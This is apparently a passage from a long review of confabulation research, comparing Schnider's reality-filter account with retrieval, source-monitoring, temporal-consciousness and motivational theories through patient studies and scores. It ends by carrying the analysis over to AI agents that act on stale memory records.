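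Like Schnider's filter, the feeling of rightness operates before conscious thought. But a memory feels right if it fits what the person is trying to remember, whereas the filter responds to a memory that does not refer to the present. Schnider cites brain recordings from healthy people as evidence that operations of this kind are distinct despite their similarity. When people recognized that a picture only resembled one they had seen before, the recordings showed a signal after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Reality filtering produces a signal at the same time, but with the opposite polarity.

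The review *Confabulations (II)* ends with the latest version of the strategic retrieval model because it can integrate elements of the other models. This flexibility also makes the model harder to refute. If confabulation requires several deficits at once, a patient who has one of them and does not confabulate is no longer evidence against the model.

Bajo and colleagues followed patients for nine months and found some support for the idea that confabulation depends on both memory and control. According to Dalla Barba and Kopelman's summary, confabulation was more severe in patients with poorer memory, especially for their own lives, and in those who made more errors on executive tests, which measure planning and control. The clearest link was with a test of making sensible estimates. These measures also correlated with changes in confabulation over time. The results fit the "dual-lesion"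 hypothesis, described in Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, that people confabulate when they have both frontal lobe damage and amnesia.

Schnider's team had found no such link in the eight confabulators they re-examined. The two findings may not conflict, because Bajo's team related test results to confabulation scores, whereas Schnider's followed people selected because they acted on false ideas. Control processes could influence how many false statements patients make without determining whether they know where they are.

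However, poor executive control in general does not fully explain confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) cites patients who confabulate without executive problems and others who have executive problems but do not confabulate. Defenders of the strategic retrieval account can answer that ordinary executive tests do not specifically measure how well patients check their memories.

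Patient M.L. is harder to explain by faulty retrieval. As The Psychologist reports, Zannino's team found that her tendency to confabulate did not vary with how hard a memory was to retrieve. She also added invented features when she copied a simple line drawing, and gave the origins of words instead of defining them. The team concluded that control can fail at a level above memory. A retrieval theory should predict more errors when retrieval is harder, and it does not obviously explain the drawing. M.L.'s errors do not suggest that she confused past and present either, so they support the idea of faulty control but cast doubt on its connection with memory.

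### Source monitoring

Someone who remembers switching off the oven may have done it this morning, done it yesterday, or only thought about doing it. *Source monitoring* means judging where, when and how one acquired a memory. *Reality monitoring*, one part of it, means telling real events from imagined ones.

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues argue that a memory has no label giving its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about the place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more about the mental work of imagining them. Most of these judgements are quick and rely on the general character of the memory. If the answer matters, people can also reason about it, for example by asking whether they were in the remembered place at that time.

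This kind of judgement can go wrong because an imagined event is unusually vivid, because a real event has left few details, or because the person settles for too little evidence. The account easily explains why some patients remember living through things they have only talked about. They mistake ideas from a conversation for memories of an event. To explain the same memories, Schnider has to add an assumption about how the brain stores unfiltered thoughts.

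Healthy people also make source errors. Dalla Barba and Kopelman describe an experiment by Garrison and colleagues in which participants more often attributed something from their own minds to the outside world than the reverse. They were also less accurate about sounds than about pictures. A brain injury might therefore exaggerate an ordinary tendency.

The main evidence that poor source monitoring doesn't fully explain confabulation comes from Johnson's own work. She and her colleagues compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal lobe damage but did not confabulate, and found that reality monitoring was equally poor in both. As Dalla Barba and La Corte note, Johnson's team accepted that this deficit may accompany confabulation but cannot be its only cause.

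Schnider similarly argues that some source memory tests resemble his own task only superficially. In these tests, people must accept items from one stage and reject equally familiar items from another, just as patients in his task must reject pictures from run 1 during run 2. But the source tests require conscious effort, activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe), and do not predict which patients will act on false ideas. In 2015 Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, including Schnider, reported that reality filtering and source monitoring also produce different electrical activity in the brain.

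These findings show that poor source monitoring is not enough to cause the condition, though it may still contribute. Johnson's comparison involved only one confabulating patient. The tests also measure slow, deliberate judgements, so they may miss a failure in the quick ones that people make most of the time.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as source monitoring. If the term covers every judgement about when someone acquired a memory, then it covers deciding that a picture came from run 1. But Schnider denies that patients need to identify the earlier episode. Someone can forget whether she heard a piece of news from a neighbour or on the radio without believing that the neighbour is still in the room.

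### A disturbed sense of personal time

A doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome how her illness had begun. She answered as a child might, saying that it started with a bad sore throat, so that she couldn't swallow or go to school, and that her mother called a doctor.

Dalla Barba and La Corte use this case to show that most confabulations sound true to anyone who does not know the patient's life. In their group's studies, less than 5 percent of confabulations were bizarre. In the most common kind, patients reported habits, routines and other repeated events as particular episodes. The Brain and Spine Institute in Paris, where Dalla Barba works, gives the example of a hospital patient who sincerely says that he went to work yesterday.

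Dalla Barba traces such errors to *temporal consciousness*, the awareness by which people remember their own past, know their present situation and anticipate their future. He separates it from *knowing consciousness*, which covers impersonal facts, including facts about time. Confabulating patients can often say who is president and suggest what medicine might achieve in the next ten years, but give wrong answers about what they did yesterday or will do tomorrow.

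This is different from losing one's sense of how long things last. Schnider found that patients who confuse reality have trouble distinguishing overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. But damage to the basal ganglia or the cerebellum, two structures that help control movement, can cause similar trouble without making people confuse reality. Schnider thinks the timing problem may be independent of the confusion.

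Dalla Barba's group tested 20 confabulating patients with a set of questions called the Confabulation Battery and found that they gave false answers about the past, present and future. Dalla Barba concludes that confabulation involves more than memory. Schnider's account also covers false plans, so the errors about the future are weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

Dalla Barba's distinction between *uniqueness* and *multiplicity* marks a clearer difference. A person can think of a pen as the one she bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque, or simply as one of many pens. Events can also be unique, like yesterday's walk along the canal, or multiple, like the walk someone takes there every day. Temporal consciousness normally deals with unique things and events, and knowing consciousness with multiple ones.

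The theory supposes that experiences change the brain without recording when they happened. A change left by a single event is usually less stable than one strengthened by repetition. To remember yesterday's lunch, temporal consciousness has to draw on the less stable kind. If a patient has lost these changes or can no longer reach them, temporal consciousness draws on the stable ones instead. When asked about yesterday, the patient then recalls a habit and experiences it as something that happened yesterday.

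This would also weaken one argument for a failed filter. The mother's memories of feeding her baby seemed to rule out missing dates as the explanation, because her brain was healthy when it stored them. But if stored memories never contain dates, healthy storage would not have prevented her confusion. She would have fed the baby so often that the feeding left an especially stable trace.

Serra, La Corte and colleagues (2014), in *Confabulators mistake multiplicity for uniqueness*, tested the central claim with four runs of a recognition task in which participants had studied some items once and others four times. Confabulators judged repeated items to be unique. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake, so amnesia alone cannot explain it.

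The result supports Dalla Barba's account more directly than the patients' stories do. Almost any theory in which patients accept whatever comes to mind would predict that habits dominate confabulations, because habits are easy to remember. Losing track of whether something happened once or several times is a more specific error. But seeing an item four times is very different from going to work for thirty years, and the study does not show that this error causes patients to act on their habits.

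Some plausible confabulations do not come from habits. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient called M.G. told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that M.G. had problems too. The radiologist did not suspect that the friend did not exist. Dalla Barba and La Corte found no evidence that M.G. had ever made such a visit. They suggest that when no suitable habit is available, the brain infers the most plausible explanation of the current situation. This explanation fits the story well, but it adds a second mechanism that has little to do with mistaking repeated events for unique ones.

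Dalla Barba's group also followed confabulations over time. According to Dalla Barba and Kopelman, many patients gave the same false answers when asked the same questions again, especially when they mistook habits for particular events. A stable store of habits would produce this consistency. Schnider's account can also explain it if the same memories keep coming to mind.

### Why Dalla Barba puts the hippocampus at the centre

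Dalla Barba and La Corte reject the idea that confabulation depends on the orbitofrontal cortex in particular, because researchers have linked confabulation to damage in more than 20 parts of the brain. They think confabulating patients all have a hippocampus that still works, at least partly or on one side. In a review of 79 confabulating patients, Gilboa and Moscovitch found none with hippocampal lesions, and Dalla Barba and La Corte list another 28 with a normal hippocampus. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides have severe amnesia, but Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that these patients do not confabulate.

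They therefore propose that the hippocampus gives information its place in a person's own past, present or future. If it is completely destroyed on both sides, the person loses temporal consciousness. If it survives but receives distorted information from damaged areas elsewhere, it places this information in personal time, and the person confabulates. In an earlier version of the model, the hippocampus only received distorted information. In the 2015 version, it also searches for particular episodes, and partial damage may lead it to select habits instead.

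Dalla Barba and La Corte predict that the location of the other damage affects the content of confabulations. Damage to areas that send information to the hippocampus, at the side and back of the brain, would produce confabulations that make little sense. Damage to areas that receive its output, including the orbitofrontal cortex, would produce plausible ones. But they also attribute bizarre confabulations to orbitofrontal damage, which blurs the prediction. They acknowledge that damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries output from the hippocampus, is another exception because it causes amnesia without confabulation.

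The claim about the hippocampus is testable, because a patient who confabulated after losing it on both sides would refute it. Schnider insists that extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation, and the dispute is partly about how much of the hippocampus survived in the young lawyer with encephalitis. Dalla Barba and La Corte discuss two other possible exceptions. The first is a study of patients with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, in whom the hippocampus was relatively spared. The second is a report of a confabulating patient whose limbic lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, was destroyed, but they say it does not document complete hippocampal damage on both sides.

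Almost any patient with some remaining tissue can therefore fit the theory. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. People need memories to confuse them, so someone with no usable memories of personal events may have little to confabulate with. A surviving hippocampus would then supply the material for confabulation without necessarily placing memories in time.

Dalla Barba and La Corte also object to every theory in which the frontal lobe checks memories. They think such theories put a small unconscious person, a *homunculus*, inside the brain to select the true memories and pass them on. The objection is fair if a theory never explains how the selection works. But a simple signal could do the checking without any understanding of the memories, and the orbitofrontal cells that fire when a monkey's reward fails to arrive may provide one. A theory in which the hippocampus infers the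 most plausible explanation of a patient's situation needs as much explaining as one in which the frontal lobe checks memories.

Dalla Barba and La Corte have two further objections specific to Schnider's account. First, they find it hard to see how the brain could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within 200 to 300 milliseconds. Schnider does not claim that it does; he says the filter acts before recognition. Second, they doubt that a task with runs minutes apart can explain confusions about events from long ago. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the task alone, but the task's close relation to disorientation partly answers it.

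### Motive

Few researchers now defend the idea that patients invent memories to avoid the embarrassment of having none, and the review *Confabulations (II)* treats it as outdated. Patients do not fill every gap in their memory, as Schnider's fake questions had suggested. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients generally do not confabulate when asked questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985.

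Among modern accounts of motive, Conway and Tacchi argued in 1996 that confabulations can help patients maintain a coherent sense of who they are. Fotopoulou and her colleagues proposed that wishful thinking biases what people with amnesia recall, making their situation seem better. On this view, amnesia or poor monitoring lets false memories through, and wishes influence which ones the patient accepts. A woman who would rather be a doctor than a patient might readily accept a memory of working at the clinic.

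The main evidence for motive is the content of the confabulations, which Fotopoulou and colleagues observed had a positive emotional bias. Alkathiri and colleagues found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognized. The recognition result is particularly useful because false recognition does not depend only on which stories a patient chooses to tell.

According to Dalla Barba and Kopelman, Turnbull suggests several ways positive feelings could have this effect. They encourage people to think in general patterns rather than details, affect how accurately people remember, and make people more susceptible to false memories. Pleasant confabulations might then help sustain the emotional state that produced them.

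A positive bias does not by itself show that patients are pursuing a wish. For most people with a severe brain injury, life before the injury was better than life in hospital, so a patient who falls back on old habits will often describe himself as healthier, busier and more independent than he is. To separate wishes from habits, researchers would need to compare memories that are equally familiar but differ in how desirable they are.

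Some confabulations are unpleasant, such as that of the man who thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter. Dalla Barba and La Corte also refer to patients with dark or negative confabulations. Liverani and colleagues add that patients who act on false ideas typically think they have business meetings or family obligations, and these beliefs show no obvious positive bias. A motivational account can allow exceptions, since its proponents claim only that confabulations are often positive. But it would become untestable if it treated every negative confabulation as a hidden wish.

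Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material affects reality filtering. They reasoned that if patients confuse reality because the filter lets positive memories through more easily, positive emotion should influence the filter. They recruited 20 healthy people but excluded one from the analysis because of poor brain recordings.

The participants did a version of Schnider's repeated recognition task with 240 photographs of landscapes, objects, animals, people and faces. Half were neutral, with an average rating of 5.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), and half were positive, with an average of 7.7. The researchers matched the two sets for brightness, contrast and visual complexity. They divided the photographs into three blocks of 80 and showed each block in two runs, one straight after the other, while 128 scalp electrodes recorded activity.

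The crucial pictures were those appearing for the first time in run 2. Participants correctly rejected 96.2 percent of the positive ones and 96.7 percent of the neutral ones. Across both runs, they were slightly slower and less accurate with positive pictures, so the emotional content had some effect.

Positive pictures also produced a more negative signal over the front of the head than neutral ones in the brain recordings. But both kinds of picture produced the signal associated with reality filtering, which in this experiment was relatively positive and appeared at about 250 to 380 milliseconds. Emotion did not significantly change the difference between first appearances and repetitions (*p* = 0.127). Liverani and colleagues concluded that positive emotion does not influence reality filtering.

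This is evidence against one way motive might cause the confusion, by making the filter less sensitive to pleasant material. If this effect were large, participants should have made clearly more false positives to pleasant pictures in run 2, or shown a weaker filtering signal for those pictures.

A small effect remains possible. The study had only 19 participants, so a non-significant result is not good evidence that the two signals are identical. Participants also got about 96 percent of answers right, which left little room for differences in errors. The positive pictures were more relaxing than the neutral ones (average arousal ratings were 3.8 and 5.2), and the lower arousal could have hidden an effect of pleasantness.

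The more important limitation is that looking at a pleasant landscape doesn't involve a wish to be well. Conway and Fotopoulou are concerned with people's beliefs about themselves, and a healthy volunteer has no reason to want a photograph to belong to run 2. Motive might also act before the filter, by making some memories more likely to come to mind, or after it, by making patients less willing to question them. It might matter only once the filter has failed. The experiment tests none of these possibilities, so Schnider could be right about how the confusion arises and Fotopoulou about what patients believe.

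### What the rivals predict that Schnider does not

The accounts are easier to tell apart by their predictions about errors unrelated to the present, or about patients whom a failed filter should affect differently.

| Account | Its distinctive prediction | What follows from Schnider's account |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic retrieval | Patients confabulate about stories and general knowledge as much as about their own lives, if both need equal searching and checking. | A failed filter alone should not make patients mix up material that has no place in time. |
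| Source monitoring | Patients who confabulate more are also worse at telling which of two past sources a memory came from, even if neither concerns the present. | Such errors may occur, but they should not predict who acts on false ideas. |
| Temporal consciousness | Patients mistake repeated events for unique ones, and nobody confabulates after losing the hippocampus on both sides. | Repetition matters only if it makes a memory more likely to come up, and severe hippocampal damage does not rule out confabulation. |
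| Motive | Of two equally familiar memories, patients more often accept the one that improves their situation. | The filter should reject both equally well, or fail equally on both. |

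## What divides the accounts, and what the patient evidence shows

Schnider's group gave the repeated recognition task to amnesic patients, and the scores separated everyone who acted on false ideas from everyone who did not. In a 2006 study, Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues gave the task to people who had survived an aneurysm, and most of those who did not confabulate scored as badly as those who did. Both groups think memories go through an early, unconscious check, but they disagree about what it checks and how much depends on one small part of the frontal lobe.

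### Does temporal context confusion single out confabulators?

As a formula, the TCC score is

TCC = FP₂ / Hits₂ − FP₁ / Hits₁

FP is the number of false positives, and the subscripts refer to the runs. A person with 36 hits and 2 false positives in each run scores 0. If her false positives rose to 20 in run 2 while her hits stayed at 36, she would score 20/36 − 2/36 = 0.5. According to Nahum, Ptak and colleagues (2010), in *Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis*, Schnider's group found that patients who acted on false ideas scored 0.3 or more, while healthy people and other patients scored less.

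In Gilboa's study, the averages for the four confabulators and the eight other aneurysm patients give these scores:

- confabulators: 26.50/29.75 − 7.25/34.25 = 0.89 − 0.21 = 0.68
- other aneurysm patients: 17.00/29.63 − 2.88/34.75 = 0.57 − 0.08 = 0.49

The published averages are 0.66 and 0.49. The small difference arises because the researchers calculated each patient's score and then averaged them.

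Both averages are well above 0.3, and six of the eight patients who did not confabulate scored as high as the confabulators. A cut-off low enough to include all four confabulators would also have included those six, so fewer than half of the patients identified would have been confabulators.

Confusing look-alike pictures with earlier ones did not single out the confabulators either. It is also a different kind of mistake, because a picture the person has never seen does not belong to an earlier run. These patients apparently had trouble rejecting anything that seemed familiar, whatever the reason.

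With only four confabulators, the study can't show that the two groups were equally confused. The confabulators' average was higher, and a larger study might find that the difference is real. But even in a study this small, six exceptions out of eight are enough to refute a claim that the score separates the groups cleanly, provided that the researchers sorted the patients correctly and the comparison was fair.

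Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, complained that modern authors stretch the term "spontaneous confabulation" to cover fantastic, grandiose or wide-ranging stories, assuming that these are just a more severe form of ordinary confabulation. His own criterion is that patients act on their ideas. Nahum and colleagues, from Schnider's group, suggest that different definitions may explain why their results differ from those of Gilboa's group, and they call the classification of patients in Gilboa's study somewhat problematic.

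This objection is fairly weak. Schnider's own group reported, in the later study of 29 amnesic patients, that Gilboa's team sorted its patients by whether they behaved inappropriately, which is close to Schnider's criterion. Nahum and colleagues also accept that the studies behind the retrieval account included patients who undeniably confused reality. And the objection would explain the six high scores only if several people in the comparison group had acted on false ideas but been classified as people who did not. It would not explain them if some of the four confabulators only told stories.

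The objection about fairness is stronger. Schnider's studies compared patients with similarly severe amnesia, and Nahum and colleagues claim that the task is accurate only for people whose delayed recall is clearly impaired. People who have had the same kind of aneurysm can differ greatly in how much they remember. Someone who remembers run 1 well has more pictures to keep out of run 2, so the same weakness in the filter might lead that person to make more errors than someone who has forgotten most of them.

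However, healthy people remember run 1 better than any of these patients and make hardly any false positives in run 2, so good memory alone can't have produced the errors. The aneurysm patients who did not confabulate went from about 3 false positives to 17 on average, so they must have had some difficulty telling the runs apart. Nahum and colleagues describe the false alarms in Gilboa's study as "occasional", which understates a rate of six out of eight.

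Schnider could reply that these patients had a weakened filter, since their aneurysms burst close to the area where he places it, but that it still worked well enough for daily life because a hospital contains many more clues about the present than a series of drawings does. This reply is plausible, but it gives up part of the original claim. The score would then indicate that a patient is at risk, and something else would determine whether the patient gets up and leaves for work.

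Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, replicated Schnider and Ptak's findings in three people who confabulated after aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery. The effect therefore does not depend on one laboratory, but three patients are too few to show how common it is in others.

In their series of 29 patients, all with severe amnesia, Nahum and colleagues found that acting on false ideas, together with disorientation, was strongly associated with failing both the recognition and extinction tasks, as Schnider predicts. But the man with the spy stories also failed both tasks, though he mostly stayed in bed and did not clearly act on his stories. False answers to questions were also associated with failure on one of the tasks, and with poor mental flexibility and a tendency to fill gaps. Failure on these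 tasks is therefore typical of patients who act on false ideas, but not exclusive to them.

Schnider's retesting of eight confabulators is still the best evidence that the score reflects more than damage in a certain area, because their scores improved as their confabulations stopped. Gilboa's study compared different people, so it does not contradict that result. Both results could be true if the score depends on the condition of the frontal lobe and confabulation requires a poor score plus another deficit.

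The two designs have opposite weaknesses. Schnider's group matched patients for amnesia but let the location of the damage vary, so a high score might come with orbitofrontal damage whether or not the patient confabulates. Gilboa's group matched patients for disease but, if Schnider is right, not for amnesia. To resolve the dispute, researchers would need patients with the same disease and equally poor delayed recall. Observers who don't know the scores would have to judge which patients act on false ideas, and researchers would have to repeat the task as the patients recover. If high scores turned up in patients who never acted on a false idea, or persisted in patients who had stopped, temporal context confusion could not be sufficient for the condition. Because the condition is rare, several hospitals would probably have to pool their patients.

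### An early check, but of what?

Gilboa and Schnider agree about more than their results on the picture task suggest. Schnider's filter and the "feeling of rightness" that Gilboa describes in *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* are both supposed to act before conscious thought. They disagree about whether this early check concerns only the present or the rightness of memories in general.

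The evidence for an early check comes from scalp electrode recordings of healthy people doing the recognition task. Schnider reports that in run 1, the responses to new and repeated pictures diverge at about 400 to 600 milliseconds, mainly at the back of the head, which he takes as a sign of recognition and renewed storage. In run 2, the response to pictures making their first appearance differs earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds. It lacks the negative voltage over the front of the head that all the other pictures, in both runs, produce at this point.

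So when the filter works, a response is missing. Analysis of recordings from the whole scalp suggested that the brain skips a stage in which large areas of the temporal and parietal lobes are active together. Schnider proposes that the filter briefly prevents this joint activity when a memory does not refer to the present. Without a working filter, a patient's outdated memory would go through that stage like any other memory.

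In run 1, new and repeated pictures both produce the negative voltage, so familiarity alone does not explain the pattern. Only pictures familiar from the wrong run lack it. The brain therefore seems to register, within about 300 milliseconds, that something is familiar but should not count.

This still doesn't decide between Gilboa and Schnider. In run 2, a memory from the earlier run is both out of date and wrong for the purpose, so it would fail a check of whether it applies to the present as well as a check for rightness. The recognition task can't distinguish the two checks because it never requires participants to use an out-of-date memory.

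Schnider's strongest evidence on this point comes from a task devised by Gilboa's group, in which healthy people produced an early signal of opposite polarity when they recognized look-alikes. He infers that the brain checks separately whether a memory matches the present and whether it matches the past. The filter's signal was also much clearer when the pictures in the two runs were identical than when they were only similar. He takes this to suggest that the filter is needed most when the present closely resembles the past.

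The opposite polarity is good evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of picture differently, but weaker evidence about what each process checks. The polarity of a scalp signal depends partly on which cells are active and how they are oriented, so one general check might produce different signals when it draws on different kinds of evidence. A look-alike differs from the stored picture in its visible details, whereas an old picture in run 2 differs only in when it appeared.

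Healthy people make so few errors that their recordings mostly show what happens when they correctly reject an old picture. The recordings do not show that people accept an old picture because the early signal has failed. To test this, researchers would need to compare correct answers with errors, ideally in patients who make many errors.

#### The lawyer who passed the retrieval tests

The case of the young lawyer also bears on this question. If the early check concerns memories in general, a patient who has lost it should produce false memories about all sorts of things, but if it concerns the present, she might be badly mistaken about where she is but not about history.

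Limbic encephalitis made a 38-year-old woman forget appointments and lose files. In the rehabilitation unit, she was sure for about two months that she was at work, and she tried to leave so often that the staff gave her a wristband that locked the doors as she approached. She then believed for two weeks that her brother was waiting to go skiing with her, and for another week that a badminton partner was somewhere in the unit. After that, she went back to believing she had cases to work on.

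When Schnider interviewed her in his white coat, she told him that they were in court and that he was a judge. He showed her his badge, and she read the words "chief physician" aloud. She accepted that he was not a judge, but she kept the rest of her story and decided that he must be a colleague who checked the quality of her work.

Nahum and colleagues gave her two tests of strategic retrieval. One was a questionnaire about her life, her current situation and general knowledge. On the two general knowledge parts she answered 4 and 5 of 15 questions correctly, while healthy people answer about 14. But she invented nothing there, and she correctly said "I don't know" to all 20 questions that called for that answer. Her false answers were about her recent life and present situation. Nahum and colleagues report four of them in their text but eight in their table.

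The other test asked for a personal event connected with each of 12 words, such as "dog" or "river", and a historical event for each of 12 others, such as "battle" or "invention". The test is meant to make searching for both kinds of memory equally demanding. The lawyer gave an answer for every word. Most of her answers were vague, but none was a confabulation. She scored 14 out of 24 on the personal events and 16 out of 24 on the historical ones, compared with an average of about 22 for healthy people.

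The recognition task gave a very different result. In run 1 she had 28 hits and 16 false positives, and in run 2 she had 13 hits and 19 false positives:

TCC = 19/13 − 16/28 = 1.46 − 0.57 = 0.89

This is far above 0.3. Nahum and colleagues conclude that a person can be severely confused about reality without failing the tests proposed for the retrieval account. They suggest that some processes create false memories and others determine whether a patient talks about them. A failed filter would be one of the first kind, while poor monitoring, personality or motive might affect how much the patient says. They allow that in people with orbitofrontal damage from an aneurysm, the tendency to tell false stories may depend on poor strategic monitoring.

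The filter account predicts that confabulators will accept more old pictures in run 2, but she accepted only three more than in run 1. Her score was high mostly because her hits, the denominator of the fraction, fell. If her hits had stayed at 28, the same false positives would have given a score of 19/28 − 16/28 = 0.11, which is in the normal range.

Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual. They point to the same wariness of run 2 in some earlier patients and see it as a sign of intact self-monitoring. That may be right for the lawyer too, but a high TCC score that comes mainly from missed repetitions is poor evidence that she failed to filter out old memories. Her result on the extinction task is more convincing. She easily learned which face to choose, but she chose it again after 65 percent of the trials that showed the choice no longer worked.

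The retrieval tests also have limits, because the lawyer may have known too little history to confabulate about it. Nahum and colleagues reply that she responded to most questions, and that if she had no such memories to monitor, poor monitoring of them could not explain why she thought she was in court. Their second point is open to doubt, because she plainly had memories of legal work, and monitoring might have failed for those.

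Nahum and colleagues also did not use Gilboa's tests with fairy tales and Bible stories. Patients have many more chances to get a detail wrong when telling a long familiar story than when giving a one-line answer about a battle. Nahum and colleagues concede that their tests cover only some components of the retrieval theory.

Other patients do seem to have a wider problem. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reports evidence of poor monitoring in general knowledge, using semantic illusions, which contain a wrong detail that is easy to overlook. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Participants only had to verify information, so the task mainly tested checking a memory rather than finding one. If confabulators miss such errors, their problem is not limited to outdated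 memories.

A single patient who passes the retrieval tests is enough to show that people can confuse reality without failing them, but not how often confabulators fail them. The two findings are compatible if several deficits commonly occur together after an aneurysm. On balance, the lawyer's case is evidence against a general breakdown of monitoring as the cause of her confusion, but weaker evidence that the filter is the cause.

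Changing the instructions could more directly separate whether a memory refers to the present from whether it is right for the task. Run 2 could include some new pictures, and participants could be asked to say "yes" to pictures they remember from run 1 and "no" to new ones. An old memory would then be right for the task, though it still would not refer to the current run. If the early signal marks what is out of date, it should appear as before. If it disappears under the new instructions, it concerns whether a memory fits what the person is trying to do, as Gilboa thinks. Healthy people could take this test, and recordings from confabulating patients before and after recovery could then show whether the same signal is missing when they confuse reality.

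### Is the orbitofrontal cortex the decisive site?

Schnider superimposed the brain lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks to months and found that they overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. When healthy people did a version of the recognition task in a scanner, their brain activity peaked in the same area. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone.

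But an overlap map of patients' lesions can mislead, because it partly shows where the disease tends to cause damage. A burst aneurysm, a common cause of the condition, tends to damage this area whether or not the person confabulates. To learn which damage is linked to confabulation, researchers have to compare the map with one of people who have the same disease but know where they are.

The series of 29 patients by Nahum and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. Counting the lesion sites in its list of patients gives this result:

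| Lesion listed | Acted on false ideas | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal | 4 | 4 |
| Other site, or none given | 6 | 15 |

Half of the patients with an orbitofrontal lesion acted on false ideas, compared with 6 of the 21 others. Schnider predicts a difference in this direction, but in a group this small, chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about one time in four.

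The count is crude, because "orbitofrontal" is a broad label and the list gives no lesion site for patients whose brains had been short of oxygen. Oxygen shortage can cause widespread damage that is hard to locate. But damage somewhere in the orbitofrontal cortex, even combined with amnesia, is evidently not sufficient.

The six confabulators without a listed orbitofrontal lesion fit the claim only through the words "or areas directly connected with it". Two had suffered oxygen loss. Two had Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, and one of these had reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The fifth had aneurysm damage to the right temporal lobe and to two deep structures, the caudate nucleus and the pallidum, on both sides of the brain. The sixth had had a stroke in the right frontal and parietal lobes.

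Schnider can account for most of these. He thinks the filter relies on circuits between the orbitofrontal cortex and deeper structures, so damage to the caudate could disconnect it. But another patient in the series had damage to the caudate on both sides and to the right frontal lobe, and was well oriented. The third patient with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome was also well oriented, although his brain damage is listed as "cerebral atrophy", the same as for one of the two who confabulated. Since the orbitofrontal cortex connects with many other areas, a rule that allows for damage to any of them is easy to satisfy after the fact. The rule would be more useful if it specified in advance which connections matter.

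Imaging healthy people avoids relying on where disease happens to cause damage, but it shows only which areas take part in a task, not which are necessary for it. Schnider reports similar orbitofrontal activity with pictures, written words and spoken words, so the response is not limited to one sense. He also warns that image distortions make this area hard to detect with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

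In *Get real*, Liverani, Freitas and colleagues (2020) corrected for such distortions in a study of 22 healthy adolescents aged 10 to 13. Earlier work had suggested that reality filtering is present by age 7 but less efficient than in adults, while the orbitofrontal cortex keeps developing for years after that age. The participants saw 30 cartoon animals twice in each run, with a break of about three minutes between runs. Their accuracy was about 90 percent or higher for every kind of picture.

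The orbitofrontal cortex was more active in run 2 than in run 1, and more active for first appearances than for repetitions. Liverani and colleagues conclude that the results confirm its role in reality filtering at this age. But under the filter account, the extra activity for first appearances should be greater in run 2, because first appearances need filtering only when there is an earlier run to rule out. The study found no sign of this difference (*p* = 0.95 for the interaction).

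A simpler explanation fits the same data. The adolescents took about an eighth of a second longer to answer in run 2, so that run was probably harder, and harder tasks often increase brain activity. First appearances might also attract more attention in both runs. With 22 participants, the study could have missed a modest interaction, but the result supports a role for the orbitofrontal cortex in the task more than a role in filtering. The researchers analysed only this area and averaged activity across all of it, so they couldn't tell whether other areas responded as strongly or whether the posterior medial part responded differently from the rest.

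The two accounts differ less on anatomy than on theory. The retrieval account places the critical damage in the orbitofrontal cortex and the adjoining ventromedial frontal cortex, and Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice describe spontaneous confabulation as commonly associated with ventromedial damage. A burst aneurysm often injures both areas. The lawyer's case does not help to separate them, since her inflammation had reached both, as well as the hippocampus, the insula and the caudate. Finding damage in these frontal areas does not favour the filter over the feeling of rightness, because either process could depend on the same tissue.

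Anatomical evidence can test whether one place is essential, and lesion network mapping is well suited to this. Researchers outline a patient's lesion on a map of connections derived from many healthy brains, then work out which distant areas the lesion is likely to affect. They could do this for patients who act on false ideas and for equally amnesic patients who do not, including those with strokes and damage to deep structures. If the first group's lesions shared a link to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex and the second group's did not, Schnider's rule about connected areas would have passed a serious test. A shared link to a wider ventromedial region would fit the retrieval account better, and one to the hippocampus would fit Dalla Barba's.

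Even a clear result would not explain the recoveries, which show that the brain can eventually do without the lost tissue. Scanning the same patients during the recognition task, both while they are confused and after the confusion ends, could show whether surviving orbitofrontal tissue or another part of the brain takes over.

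## How an agent comes to act on a stale record

Researchers can directly read much of what happens between an AI agent's memory and the action it leads to, because the program that runs the agent can log everything the model receives and does. In patients, they have to infer this from lesions and scalp recordings. An agent's log shows whether any sign of a change had reached the agent before it answered, but researchers can't tell from the log why the model gave a particular answer.

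This lets us separate two errors. With an *unannounced change*, the world has changed but the agent has received no evidence of it. With *unused evidence*, the agent has received evidence of the change but does not base its answer or action on it. Information the agent could look up, such as the current contents of a file, counts as received only once the agent has looked it up.

When a value changes without notice, an agent cannot know the new one, though it may have good reason to suspect that the old one no longer holds. In other cases, the agent already has evidence that should change what it does but fails to use it. The same file, price or task can lead to either error, depending on what information reaches the agent and when.

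### A file that someone else edits

In the online shop example, the configuration file gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. A coding agent reads the file at 10:00, and a copy enters its context. The copy is correct at that moment.

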